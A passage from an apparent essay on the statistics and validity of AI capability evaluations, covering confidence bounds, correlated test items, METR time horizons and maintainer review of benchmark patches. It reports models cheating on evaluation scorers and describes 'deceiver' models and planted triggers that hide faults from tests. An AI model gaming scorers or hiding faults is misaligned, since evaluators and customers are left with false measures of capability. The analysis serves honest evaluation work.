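Suppose 20 of the company's 170 passes left the bug in place, and 8 of its 30 failures were good patches. Then the model fixed 158 of the 200 bugs, or 79%, although its pass rate was 85%. If there had been 20 wrong passes and 20 wrong failures, the pass rate would have matched the share of bugs fixed, but 40 verdicts would still have been wrong.

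False passes become more likely when passing takes less work than meeting the goal. A system that minimises work will then produce outputs that pass the test without meeting the goal. The evaluator's decision about how to treat such runs can matter more than anything else in the evaluation.

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives an extreme example. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated:

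| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider these estimates robust, but their range shows how much they depend on the rule for counting cheating runs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at hard tasks, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheating runs. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success.

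A customer who needs the work done should use the 40%, because a result obtained by cheating is useless to them. Discarding the cheating runs treats them as non-attempts, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol would. This gives a fair estimate of capability only if the model, without cheating, would have done as well on those tasks as it did on the others. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, discarding those runs removes the hardest tasks, and 57% is too high. Counting the cheating runs as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means.

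As measures of capability, 40% and 70% are best read as lower and upper limits, because the model could have passed anywhere from none to all of the 30 runs if it hadn't cheated. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to repeat those tasks with a scorer that the model can't exploit.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some rival explanations predict the same outputs as the capability in every case an evaluator can construct. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model and changing its internal representations as well as its input. If a model adds 23 and 34, some part of its internal state should represent the 23, and changing that part to represent 24 should change the answer to 58. If the model only recalls that "23 + 34" goes with 57, there is no reason to expect the answer to change to 58.

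Evidence about a model's internal representations would help most where the perturbation test is weakest. In translation, for example, nearly every change to the sentence changes the task, but an evaluator could check whether the model uses the same internal representation for a word and its equivalent in another language. Such evidence would also help when a model attempts too few items for its success rate to be informative.

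A model's written reasoning can show that it recalled a published solution, as it did with GPT-5.2 and the "edit_only" parameter. But it is not a substitute for other checks because, as Hu and colleagues note, stated reasoning does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Experiments on a model's internal parts can also be ambiguous. Sunehag points out that removing a stored component may make no difference because the system has another copy or another method. Suppose researchers locate a memorised patch inside the model and disable it. If the model still fixes the bug, it didn't need that memory, but it may have used it the first time. If the model now fails, it depended on the component, but the researchers still have to show that they didn't also disable something the model needs for fixing bugs in general. They can check this by testing the altered model on new bugs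 of similar difficulty.

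## How much a given number of passes supports

Even if the company has checked its reports and its scorer and is satisfied that every pass was genuine, it has only a sample, and a model can do well on one by luck. How strongly the passes support a claim depends on how much independent evidence they provide and how high the claimed success rate is.

### A perfect run

In the simplest case, the evaluator draws *n* items at random from the target domain, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share *f* of the domain, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The evaluator finds the failure rate at which a perfect run would have a 5% chance:

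(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model passes 100 out of 100 items, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3.0%, because a model that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. For *n* passes in *n* items, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n* once *n* reaches a few dozen.

| Items, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
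|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

"95% confidence" means that an evaluator who always uses this rule will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of failing on less than 3.0% of cases, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives almost the same bound, 2.9%.

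### Runs with some failures

The company claims the model fixes at least 80% of reports. Suppose the 200 reports it tested the model on were drawn at random from all reports. A model that fixes exactly 80% would pass 170 or more about 4% of the time, and 169 or more about 6% of the time. So 170 passes, the company's result, is the lowest score that supports the claim with 95% confidence.

A model with a true fix rate of 85% would reach 170 only about 55% of the time, so a test of this size would reject a good enough model almost as often as it accepted one. With about 370 reports and the same standard of confidence, that model would pass 80% of the time. The company can do this calculation before it runs the test.

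Many evaluators use a simpler formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language model tests. After a perfect run, however, *p* is 1, so the formula gives a margin of zero no matter how few items the model passed.

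Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known success rates on tests of up to 100 items and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They advise against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a standard correction, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval treats every success rate as equally likely before the test. After *a* passes and *b* failures, the success rate then follows a Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution, and the evaluator reports its middle 95%. For 20 passes in 20, the interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. They also describe the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true success rate at least as often as stated but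 tends to be wider than necessary. The table above gives its one-sided bounds for perfect runs.

### Items that pass or fail together

These calculations assume that each item is independent of the others. Now suppose that the 100 items form ten families of ten, such as ten templates with ten variants each. If a model passes one variant, it will probably pass the others. The formula used earlier to weight families of different sizes also gives the worth of such a sample:

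effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is again the correlation within a family. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 items count for 100/5.5, or about 18. After a perfect run, the bound on the failure rate is then about 15% instead of 3.0%.

A model that fails on 15% of cases can still pass 100 in a row if its failures are concentrated in some families. Suppose it fails on 57% of items in 26% of families and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 15%, and the correlation between items in the same family is 0.5. The chance that ten random families include none of those it fails in is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, and the model then gets a perfect score. This pattern is close to the worst possible for a correlation of 0.5. If success rates varied more gradually between families, following a beta distribution, the upper bound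 on the failure rate would be about 10%.

A perfect run can't show how strong the correlation is, because evaluators detect correlation from failures that cluster in some families, and a perfect run has no failures. A run of 100 passes is consistent with a correlation of 0, which gives a bound of 3.0%, and with a correlation of 1, which leaves only ten pieces of evidence and gives a bound of 26%. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation from the results themselves. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones, so its 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. But after a perfect run, the clustered formula also gives a standard error of zero, and Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable in small tests generally.

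The evaluator therefore needs an estimate of the correlation from somewhere else, such as earlier results on similar items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic templates described in the previous section:

- When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score of a small model varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points.
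- Intervals that ignored the templates stayed equally narrow in both cases. In the second case, 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time.
- Pilot results on 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74. Widening the intervals by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, brought them back to roughly 95%.
- An alternative that used only the ten templates in the test, by resampling whole templates, contained the right value 85% of the time.

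Items from the same source aren't always so alike. For 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that results on bugs from the same project typically correlated at only about 0.04. Even so, 40 bugs from two projects provided about as much evidence as 26 bugs chosen at random. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict this reduction for a typical new system, though individual systems varied a good deal.

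Correlation within projects matters less to the bug-fixing company because its test includes all twenty projects its claim covers, so it can't have missed a difficult one by chance. If it extended the claim to projects it hadn't sampled, a correlation of 0.04 would make its 200 reports equivalent to about 147 independent ones. Correlation within other families, such as reports that all come from one faulty library, could still weaken its evidence.

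### Running the same item again

If the company runs the model ten times on each of 100 reports and sees 1,000 passes, the bound on the failure rate over all reports is still 3.0%, not 0.3%, because the extra runs only add to what the company knows about those 100 reports.

Miller separates the two sources of chance in a score:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item / *K*) / *n*

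where *K* is the number of runs per item. Repeating items reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, a model's chances of passing spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. One run on each of 100 items then gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and ten runs on each give 3.2 points. The company could get the same precision from one run on each of 250 items. However often it repeats the 100 items, the standard error will stay above 2.9 points. If it treats the 1,000 results as independent, it will report 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

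Turning off the randomness in the model's output doesn't help either. If the items are true-or-false questions, the model will then give its more likely answer every time, so it will pass the same half of the items on every run and fail the rest. Miller points out that this triples the variance between items, which repeated runs can't reduce.

Only repeated runs can distinguish a model that fixes each bug in 85% of attempts from one that always fixes the same 85% of bugs and never the rest, since both score about 85%. A customer who can recognise a bad patch and try again would much prefer the first model.

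### The pass mark

How much a test supports also depends on the success rate that the evaluator demands. METR's time horizons show how large the effect can be, because METR calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time as well as the one for 50%. Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons* that METR ran each model about eight times on each task, and then fitted a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Written out, the curve is

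P(success) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory.

METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 that newer models have since overtaken, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The pass mark also changes how much progress the model seems to represent, since its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, while its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

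Based on these two numbers, the odds of success fell by a third each time task length doubled, so the curve predicts that the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks. "Claude Opus 4.5 can do one-hour software tasks" is therefore true of METR's tasks if "can" means "usually", but false if it means "at least 80% of the time".

Neither horizon is precise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These results come from METR's original suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer; the revised suite has 31 and gives narrower intervals. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR warns that if a model gets better at the hard tasks on which it succeeds 20% of the time, the curve can flatten, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at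 anything.

A 99% success rate is even harder to establish. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable because there were too few tasks to determine the curve at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the table above, where supporting a 99% success rate takes 299 passes without a failure. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty for such a measurement. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

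### Several environments at once

A model can have a high success rate over the whole domain and still do poorly in part of it, so an evaluator may want a guarantee for each part. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out how many tests this takes. It defines a capability as any quantity that depends only on the pattern of the model's results over the whole target domain, such as the average failure rate, a list of failure rates in different settings, or the worst rate on that list. *Certifying* a capability means estimating it to within a stated error *ε*, with a stated chance *δ* of being wrong, whatever the model.

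They call each setting an *environment*, meaning a way of drawing cases. Each of the company's projects could be one, as could the mix of bugs each customer reports. If *m* environments have nothing in common, results in one are no evidence about the others, so the evaluator has to test each separately. Measuring one failure rate to within *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² tests, so measuring all *m* takes on the order of *m*/*ε*². For a margin of 5 points, each environment needs about 385 tests, and twenty environments need about 7,700. Being confident that all twenty estimates are right at once takes more. Asking only for the worst failure rate doesn't reduce the number of tests, because any of the environments could be the worst.

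The number falls if the environments overlap. The evaluator draws all the tests from one mixture *q*, and estimates each environment's failure rate with the frequency weights *p*/*q* described earlier, where *p* is now that environment's own mix of cases. Large weights make an estimate imprecise, so the evaluator chooses the mixture that does best for the environment it serves worst. The *χ²-radius* *V* measures how well the best mixture does:

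1 + *V* = the average of (*p*/*q*)² over tests from *q*, in the worst-served environment, for the best choice of *q*

If the environments are identical, every weight is 1 and *V* = 0. If *m* environments don't overlap at all, an equal mixture is best. For each environment, the weight is then *m* on its own cases, which make up 1/*m* of the tests, and zero on the others. The average squared weight is *m*²/*m* = *m*, so *V* = *m* − 1.

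Most real cases fall in between. Suppose twenty customers report display faults and calculation faults, each customer's share of display faults is between 20% and 80%, and faults of the same kind are equally hard to fix whoever reports them. The evaluator draws half the test items from each kind. For a customer with 80% display faults, display faults have a weight of 1.6 and calculation faults a weight of 0.4, so 1 + *V* is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of (1 + *V*) log(*m*/*δ*)/*ε*² items are enough to measure every environment's failure rate. One shared test for the twenty customers therefore needs roughly a fifteenth as many items as twenty separate tests.

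They also show that a test needs at least on the order of *V*/*ε*² items, provided that no environment concentrates on cases that the test almost never draws. Whether the result holds without this condition is an open question. The saving also depends on what the evaluator knows. The theory assumes that the evaluator knows exactly which cases each environment contains and how common they are, but the company doesn't know what its customers will report next year.

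### Claims about every case

Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for claims that allow no failures, such as "the model always adds correctly". Suppose the domain consists of all strings of 30 bits (ones and zeros), or about 1.07 billion cases. One model is right on every case, and another is right on all but 2,001 consecutive cases that start at a random place. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tests has at most a 19% chance of testing any of those 2,001 cases. At least 81% of the time, both models pass every test, and no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

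In general, an evaluator who makes *T* tests cannot reliably count a model's failures to within *M* if *T*(2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of the total number of cases. Choosing each test in light of the earlier results doesn't help. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either, because the faulty model needs only a small added check on whether the input lies between two numbers.

The result doesn't undermine claims about success rates. The faulty model is wrong on about one case in 540,000, so it does fail on fewer than 1% of cases, and a few hundred random tests can support that claim, though not the claim that it never fails.

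Testing can also miss far more common faults. Suppose a model goes wrong when ten yes-or-no features of the input have one particular combination, and each of the 1,024 combinations is equally common. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. The evaluator needs 3,067 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it. An evaluator who knew which ten features mattered could be certain of finding it with 1,024 tests, one for each combination.

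### Deceivers

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, build such faults. They pick *t* bits of the input and sort all possible inputs into 2ᵗ blocks, one for each pattern of those bits. For each block, they construct a *deceiver*, a model that agrees with the correct one outside the block but gives the same answer to every input inside it. That answer is wrong for at least half the block's inputs. Because the blocks don't overlap, a single test can expose at most one deceiver, so ruling out all of them takes at least 2ᵗ tests, which is over a million for *t* = 20.

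Deceivers need very little extra machinery. In a threshold circuit, a network of units that each switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough, one extra unit can recognise the block and override the answer. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the same override takes one extra attention head (a component that gathers information from other parts of the input) and six extra numbers at each position. Some functions are easy to certify if the evaluator knows the model has no spare components, but certifying them takes exponentially many tests if the model might have even one. The proof covers a simplified kind of transformer.

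Accepting a small number of mistakes barely reduces the number of tests needed, because a deceiver can exceed that number and still be wrong in only a tiny part of the domain. If the evaluator instead accepts a fixed share of mistakes, such as 1%, a manageable number of well-chosen tests is enough, though 1% of an enormous domain is still an enormous number of mistakes.

To see whether ordinary training produces anything similar, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to check addition. Each model saw two numbers and a proposed sum, and had to say whether the sum was right. During training it also learned to predict the correct digits and carries. They accepted a model only when it made no errors on two fixed checks. For 10-bit numbers, each check used 20,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair came with the correct sum and every sum that differed from it by one bit, which made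 240,000 questions. They accepted 150 models for each length of number and tested them on pairs that none had seen:

| Length of the numbers | Questions in the final test | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same question. Ten questions would expose them all, but only someone who already knew where the errors were could choose them. An evaluator drawing questions at random from the final test would need 3,010,601 of them, or 96%, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. The share is this high because at least one of the models makes only one error, and the chance of finding a single error equals the share of questions drawn.

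Still, even the worst of the ten models is wrong only about once in 108,000 questions. The experiment counts against the claim that such a model always adds correctly, but not against the claim that it's right 99.99% of the time. The models had only about 205,000 parameters each, so the numbers don't carry over to large language models.

### Do real errors hide this way?

One objection to both papers is that their proofs concern the worst case. A model could have its errors where nobody looks, but training may rarely produce a model that is perfect except in one arbitrary block. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis accept that this is an open question, and their own results support both sides. The errors came from ordinary training, without any inserted trigger, and still rarely coincided. But they weren't scattered evenly. At 10 bits, 90% of the questions that any model got wrong were in the third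 of questions with either the correct sum or a sum wrong in one of its three highest bits. An evaluator who guessed this could search more efficiently, though at 12 bits one faulty model had no errors in that region.

The reply works only if the evaluator can show that errors have the right structure, as in an example from Wu and colleagues. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if the evaluator knows that a model computes *some* parity function of 30 bits, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong function. There are 2³⁰ parity functions, and any particular wrong one passes 40 random tests with probability 1/2⁴⁰. The chance that at least one wrong function passes all 40 is therefore less than one in a thousand, so 40 passes practically prove that the model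 is right on all 1.07 billion inputs.

For a language model, the evaluator would need a similar reason to think that any fault would affect a fair share of cases. If every possible fault affected at least 1% of the domain, 299 random passes would rule out any given fault with 95% confidence, and about 990 would rule out all of a thousand such faults with the same confidence. Evidence that the model handles all the cases by the same internal mechanism, or a record of earlier models whose known faults were all common, would support this assumption. A perfect score on the test can't support it, because deceivers also get perfect scores.

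The assumption is least safe when someone may have tampered with the model. A person who plants a hidden trigger in the training data will choose one that testers are unlikely to try, and the worst case in the proofs then occurs.

### When every attempt fails

The same arithmetic applies to a model that never succeeds. If it fails all 100 independent attempts at a harmful task, its success rate could still be as high as 3.0%. As with a perfect run, it is impossible to tell from the results alone whether the attempts were independent.

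A success rate for single attempts may also be little help in predicting whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) examines what can be inferred about a long campaign when every recorded attempt has failed. It considers a task with several milestones that the model must pass in order. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone in turn, from a prepared state, and records whether it gets past. Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 because complete successes are too rare to observe directly.

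What the record supports depends on what a failure costs the model. Suppose there are four milestones and the model fails ten times at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that a campaign has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The calculation goes as follows:

1. If the model passed each milestone with probability *p*, it would fail all 40 runs with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives *p* = 8.8%, the highest common value that the record allows.
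2. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of *p*⁴, or about 0.006%. In a campaign of *B* attempts, such a run can end in at most *B* − 3 places. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (*B* − 3)*p*⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends this to 185.
3. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among the *B* attempts. The chance of that stays below 1% for 10 attempts but exceeds it for 11.

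An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also check combinations in which *p* differs between milestones. The same 40 failures support a campaign of 169 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. The gap grows with the length of the campaign. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and about 16 million in the second. The second case applies to an attacker who can save a computer's state and return to it after every mistake.

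Both numbers depend on an assumption that the test doesn't check. Whatever has happened earlier in a real campaign, the model's chance of passing a milestone must be no higher than it was from the prepared state. This assumption fails if the model learns from its mistakes, or if the outcomes of attempts in a campaign share a cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the model hits on an approach that gets it past every milestone, and in the others nothing works. Single attempts from fresh starts would still succeed 8.8% of the time, but the chance of passing all four milestones in a row would also be 8.8%, not 0.006%. The bound also fails if the model finds a route that avoids the milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that an earlier study found milestone-based estimates can be lower than models' actual success rates on whole tasks.

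Failures are also evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model made real attempts under conditions at least as good as those an attacker could provide.

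## Carrying a test result over to real work

The calculations so far give a pass rate over the target domain under test conditions, but the company wants working software. After a patch passes, a programmer has to read it, perhaps correct it, and decide whether to *merge* it (add it to the project's official code). The merged code then has to keep working.

An evaluator could study these stages separately and combine the results. Reynolds, who applied Goodman's riddle to AI tests, argues that the combination can fail even when every separate result is sound.

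### Two sound results that don't combine

Reynolds writes the principle as

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ means making *C*₁ first and then *C*₂. Good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the two in sequence.

In his first example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the text it needs for each one. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. Even if both results are true, a fifth of the final memos could be wrong because the product missed a decisive case. The model never had to search in the test, and the lawyers checked only for invented citations.

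Reynolds calls this *spurious adjacency*, because the two studies only seem to meet. The evaluator can detect it by comparing the same five fields that make up the claim record. For the bug-fixing company, the comparison might look like this:

| Field | What the test covered | What a study of code review covered |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model in its harness | The model and a programmer who edits its patches |
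| Population | All confirmed bugs | Bugs that programmers chose to give the model |
| Conditions | One attempt, no feedback | Several rounds of comments |
| Outcome | The patch passes the checks | The programmer merges the patch |
| Period | Reports from last year | Reports from this spring |

Wherever a field differs, the evaluator needs evidence that the difference is harmless or a further study to cover it.

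Results can fail to combine even if all five fields match. Suppose a strong and a weak model each write 1,000 patches for the same bugs. The strong model writes 100 faulty patches, and reviewers catch 70 of them. The weak model writes 300, and reviewers catch 290 because its mistakes are obvious. Across both models, reviewers catch 360 of 400 faulty patches, or 90%. Applying that 90% to each model gives a prediction that reviewers will miss 10 faulty patches from the strong model and 30 from the weak one, when they actually miss 30 from the strong model and 10 from the weak one.

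The correct calculation is

P(fault after review | model) = P(fault before review | model) × P(reviewer misses it | fault, model)

The last term depends on the model as well as the fault, and the 90% figure averages over differences between models. Reynolds therefore requires the analysis to include anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the kind of mistake a model makes. The evaluator must also carry forward the uncertainty of each step and account for any dependence between studies that share items, scorers or related models. If two bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%.

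One could object that "fault" was too coarse an outcome, and that recording obvious and subtle faults separately would have revealed the mismatch. Reynolds accepts this repair as legitimate. He also accepts that Kane's argument-based view of validity already has room for these assumptions, and he offers his audit as a way to find them. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators who use the audit make better decisions, and he suggests testing that.

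### Composition, convergence and replacement

Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which two studies can both bear on a decision:

- In *composition*, the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. Test scores predict how many faulty patches a model writes, and the number of faulty patches predicts how many faults remain after review.
- In *convergence*, separate studies support the same claim. A test, an expert's opinion and an experiment on the model's internal parts might all suggest that it can reason.
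- In *replacement*, a study of actual use makes the earlier test unnecessary for the decision. If programmers try the model on the company's own bugs and record the results, the company doesn't need to know whether a benchmark score would have predicted them.

If the final claim would still have support without the earlier study, the studies probably don't form a chain.

Test scores that converge can still be misleading about behaviour. Reynolds cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Scores for sexism and racism rose together, as theory predicts. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behaviour on matching practical tasks, the order for both traits was the opposite of the questionnaire order.

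### The legal-research case

Reynolds illustrates a full audit with an invented case. A developer reports a high score on legal questions that come with their source texts. An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use a product built on the same model. The product searches a legal database and drafts a one-page memo for a lawyer to check line by line. The group would allow its use only for questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable.

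The group tests the product as follows:

1. It develops the prompt and scoring rules on old files, then freezes the model, database, prompt and review instructions.
2. It takes 200 later requests of each kind, one per client file.
3. Before the product writes anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo must cite, and then settle their disagreements.
4. The product writes two drafts per request. For one of them, the group inserts similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results.
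5. Different lawyers review the two drafts. Scorers who don't know which draft is which count the defective memos before and after review. A memo is defective if it has a citation that leads nowhere, cites a passage that doesn't support its point, or omits a required authority.

The group wants at most 3% of final memos to be defective. It treats a use as supported if the 95% upper bound is below 3% and no dead citation remains, and as defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or a dead citation remains. Anything else is unresolved. These are the invented results:

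| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
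| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Under normal conditions, review corrects 37 of 38 defective memos about termination clauses but only 34 of 52 about notice periods. If the group had measured review on termination clauses alone and assumed it worked equally well elsewhere, it would have expected review to leave one or two of the notice memos uncorrected instead of 18.

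The study doesn't show whether the developer's score predicted any of this. The group tested only one product, and a single score can't explain why some requests failed and others didn't. To find out, the group would have to run several systems on the same requests and compare their scores with their defect rates. The group can use its local study instead of the score for its own decision, but the study doesn't cover a later version of the model or database.

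Even a product that makes defective final memos only 1% of the time would usually fail this standard, because it has only about a 40% chance of having at most one defect in 200 memos. Reynolds suggests that a smaller firm could start with an audit of closed files and a trial alongside ordinary work if it accepts a narrower permission.

Some vendors of legal research tools skipped the local study and advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found no empirical evidence for these claims. In a test whose design they registered beforehand, tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and a Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The vendors had inferred the quality of the answers from the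 quality of one component, the databases. These figures are for answers that no lawyer had checked, and the products may have changed since.

### What an average erases

An evaluator may be unable to take the next step because an earlier report gives only an average. Reynolds constructs three situations in which a model attempts 100 items under normal conditions and again under altered ones:

- **A:** No item's score changes.
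- **B:** Fifty items improve by 0.2 and fifty get worse by 0.2.
- **C:** No item's score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.8 both times, as they would if the model failed on them in 80% of attempts.

The average change is zero in A, B and C. The average absolute change is 0.2 in B and zero in A and C. No measure of change can separate A from C, because the serious failures in C stay the same.

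Reynolds also simulated data in which the worst items were equally bad under both conditions. The estimated fall in the worst-affected tenth was 0.0013 (true value 0), and the estimated loss in the riskiest tenth was 0.7911 (true value 0.80). The simulation shows that the right calculation can find such failures when item-level results are available, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Something like B happened in the experiments described earlier. Adding nonsense to benchmark questions often changed average accuracy far less than it changed results on individual questions.

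A company that plans to check every patch to its payment code needs to know how many failures are in that code, and an overall pass rate doesn't show this. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep the results for each item, the groups that items came from, the prompts and tools, and the exact model version. If the data are sensitive, an independent auditor could examine them.

### Code that passes its tests

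METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic checks with human review. (A PR, or *pull request*, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

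The maintainers approved 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with automatic checks, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the checks.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 fixes, the true figure could easily be as low as 55%. The gap would then be about 16 points, so the finding would still hold, but the size of the gap is less certain than the margins of error suggest.

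Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code, so the checks were unsound in those cases. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the checks were never meant to measure. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again.

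The gap also varied from 18 points on one project to 43 on another. The reviewers worked on old problems without the automatic tools they normally use, and newer models have replaced all five. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used much larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one, so a rejected patch could still save time.

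Ehrenberg (2026) reports "tasteful" solve rates for newer models on Senior SWE-Bench, a commercial coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached 34.7% with one attempt per task. A panel of language models, rather than maintainers, made the judgements, so someone would still have to check whether maintainers agree with them.

In actual use, programmers merge most of the patches that AI agents write. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that agents opened between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 81% of them. This doesn't contradict METR, because the 81% describes agents working with people. In 79% of cases, a single developer read the agent's code, corrected it where necessary and handled the merge. Developers had also chosen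 tasks they thought suitable for the agent.

### Research that runs but doesn't persuade

A similar gap appeared when agents had to do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had $3,000 of model use, graphics processors, internet access and six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

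The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

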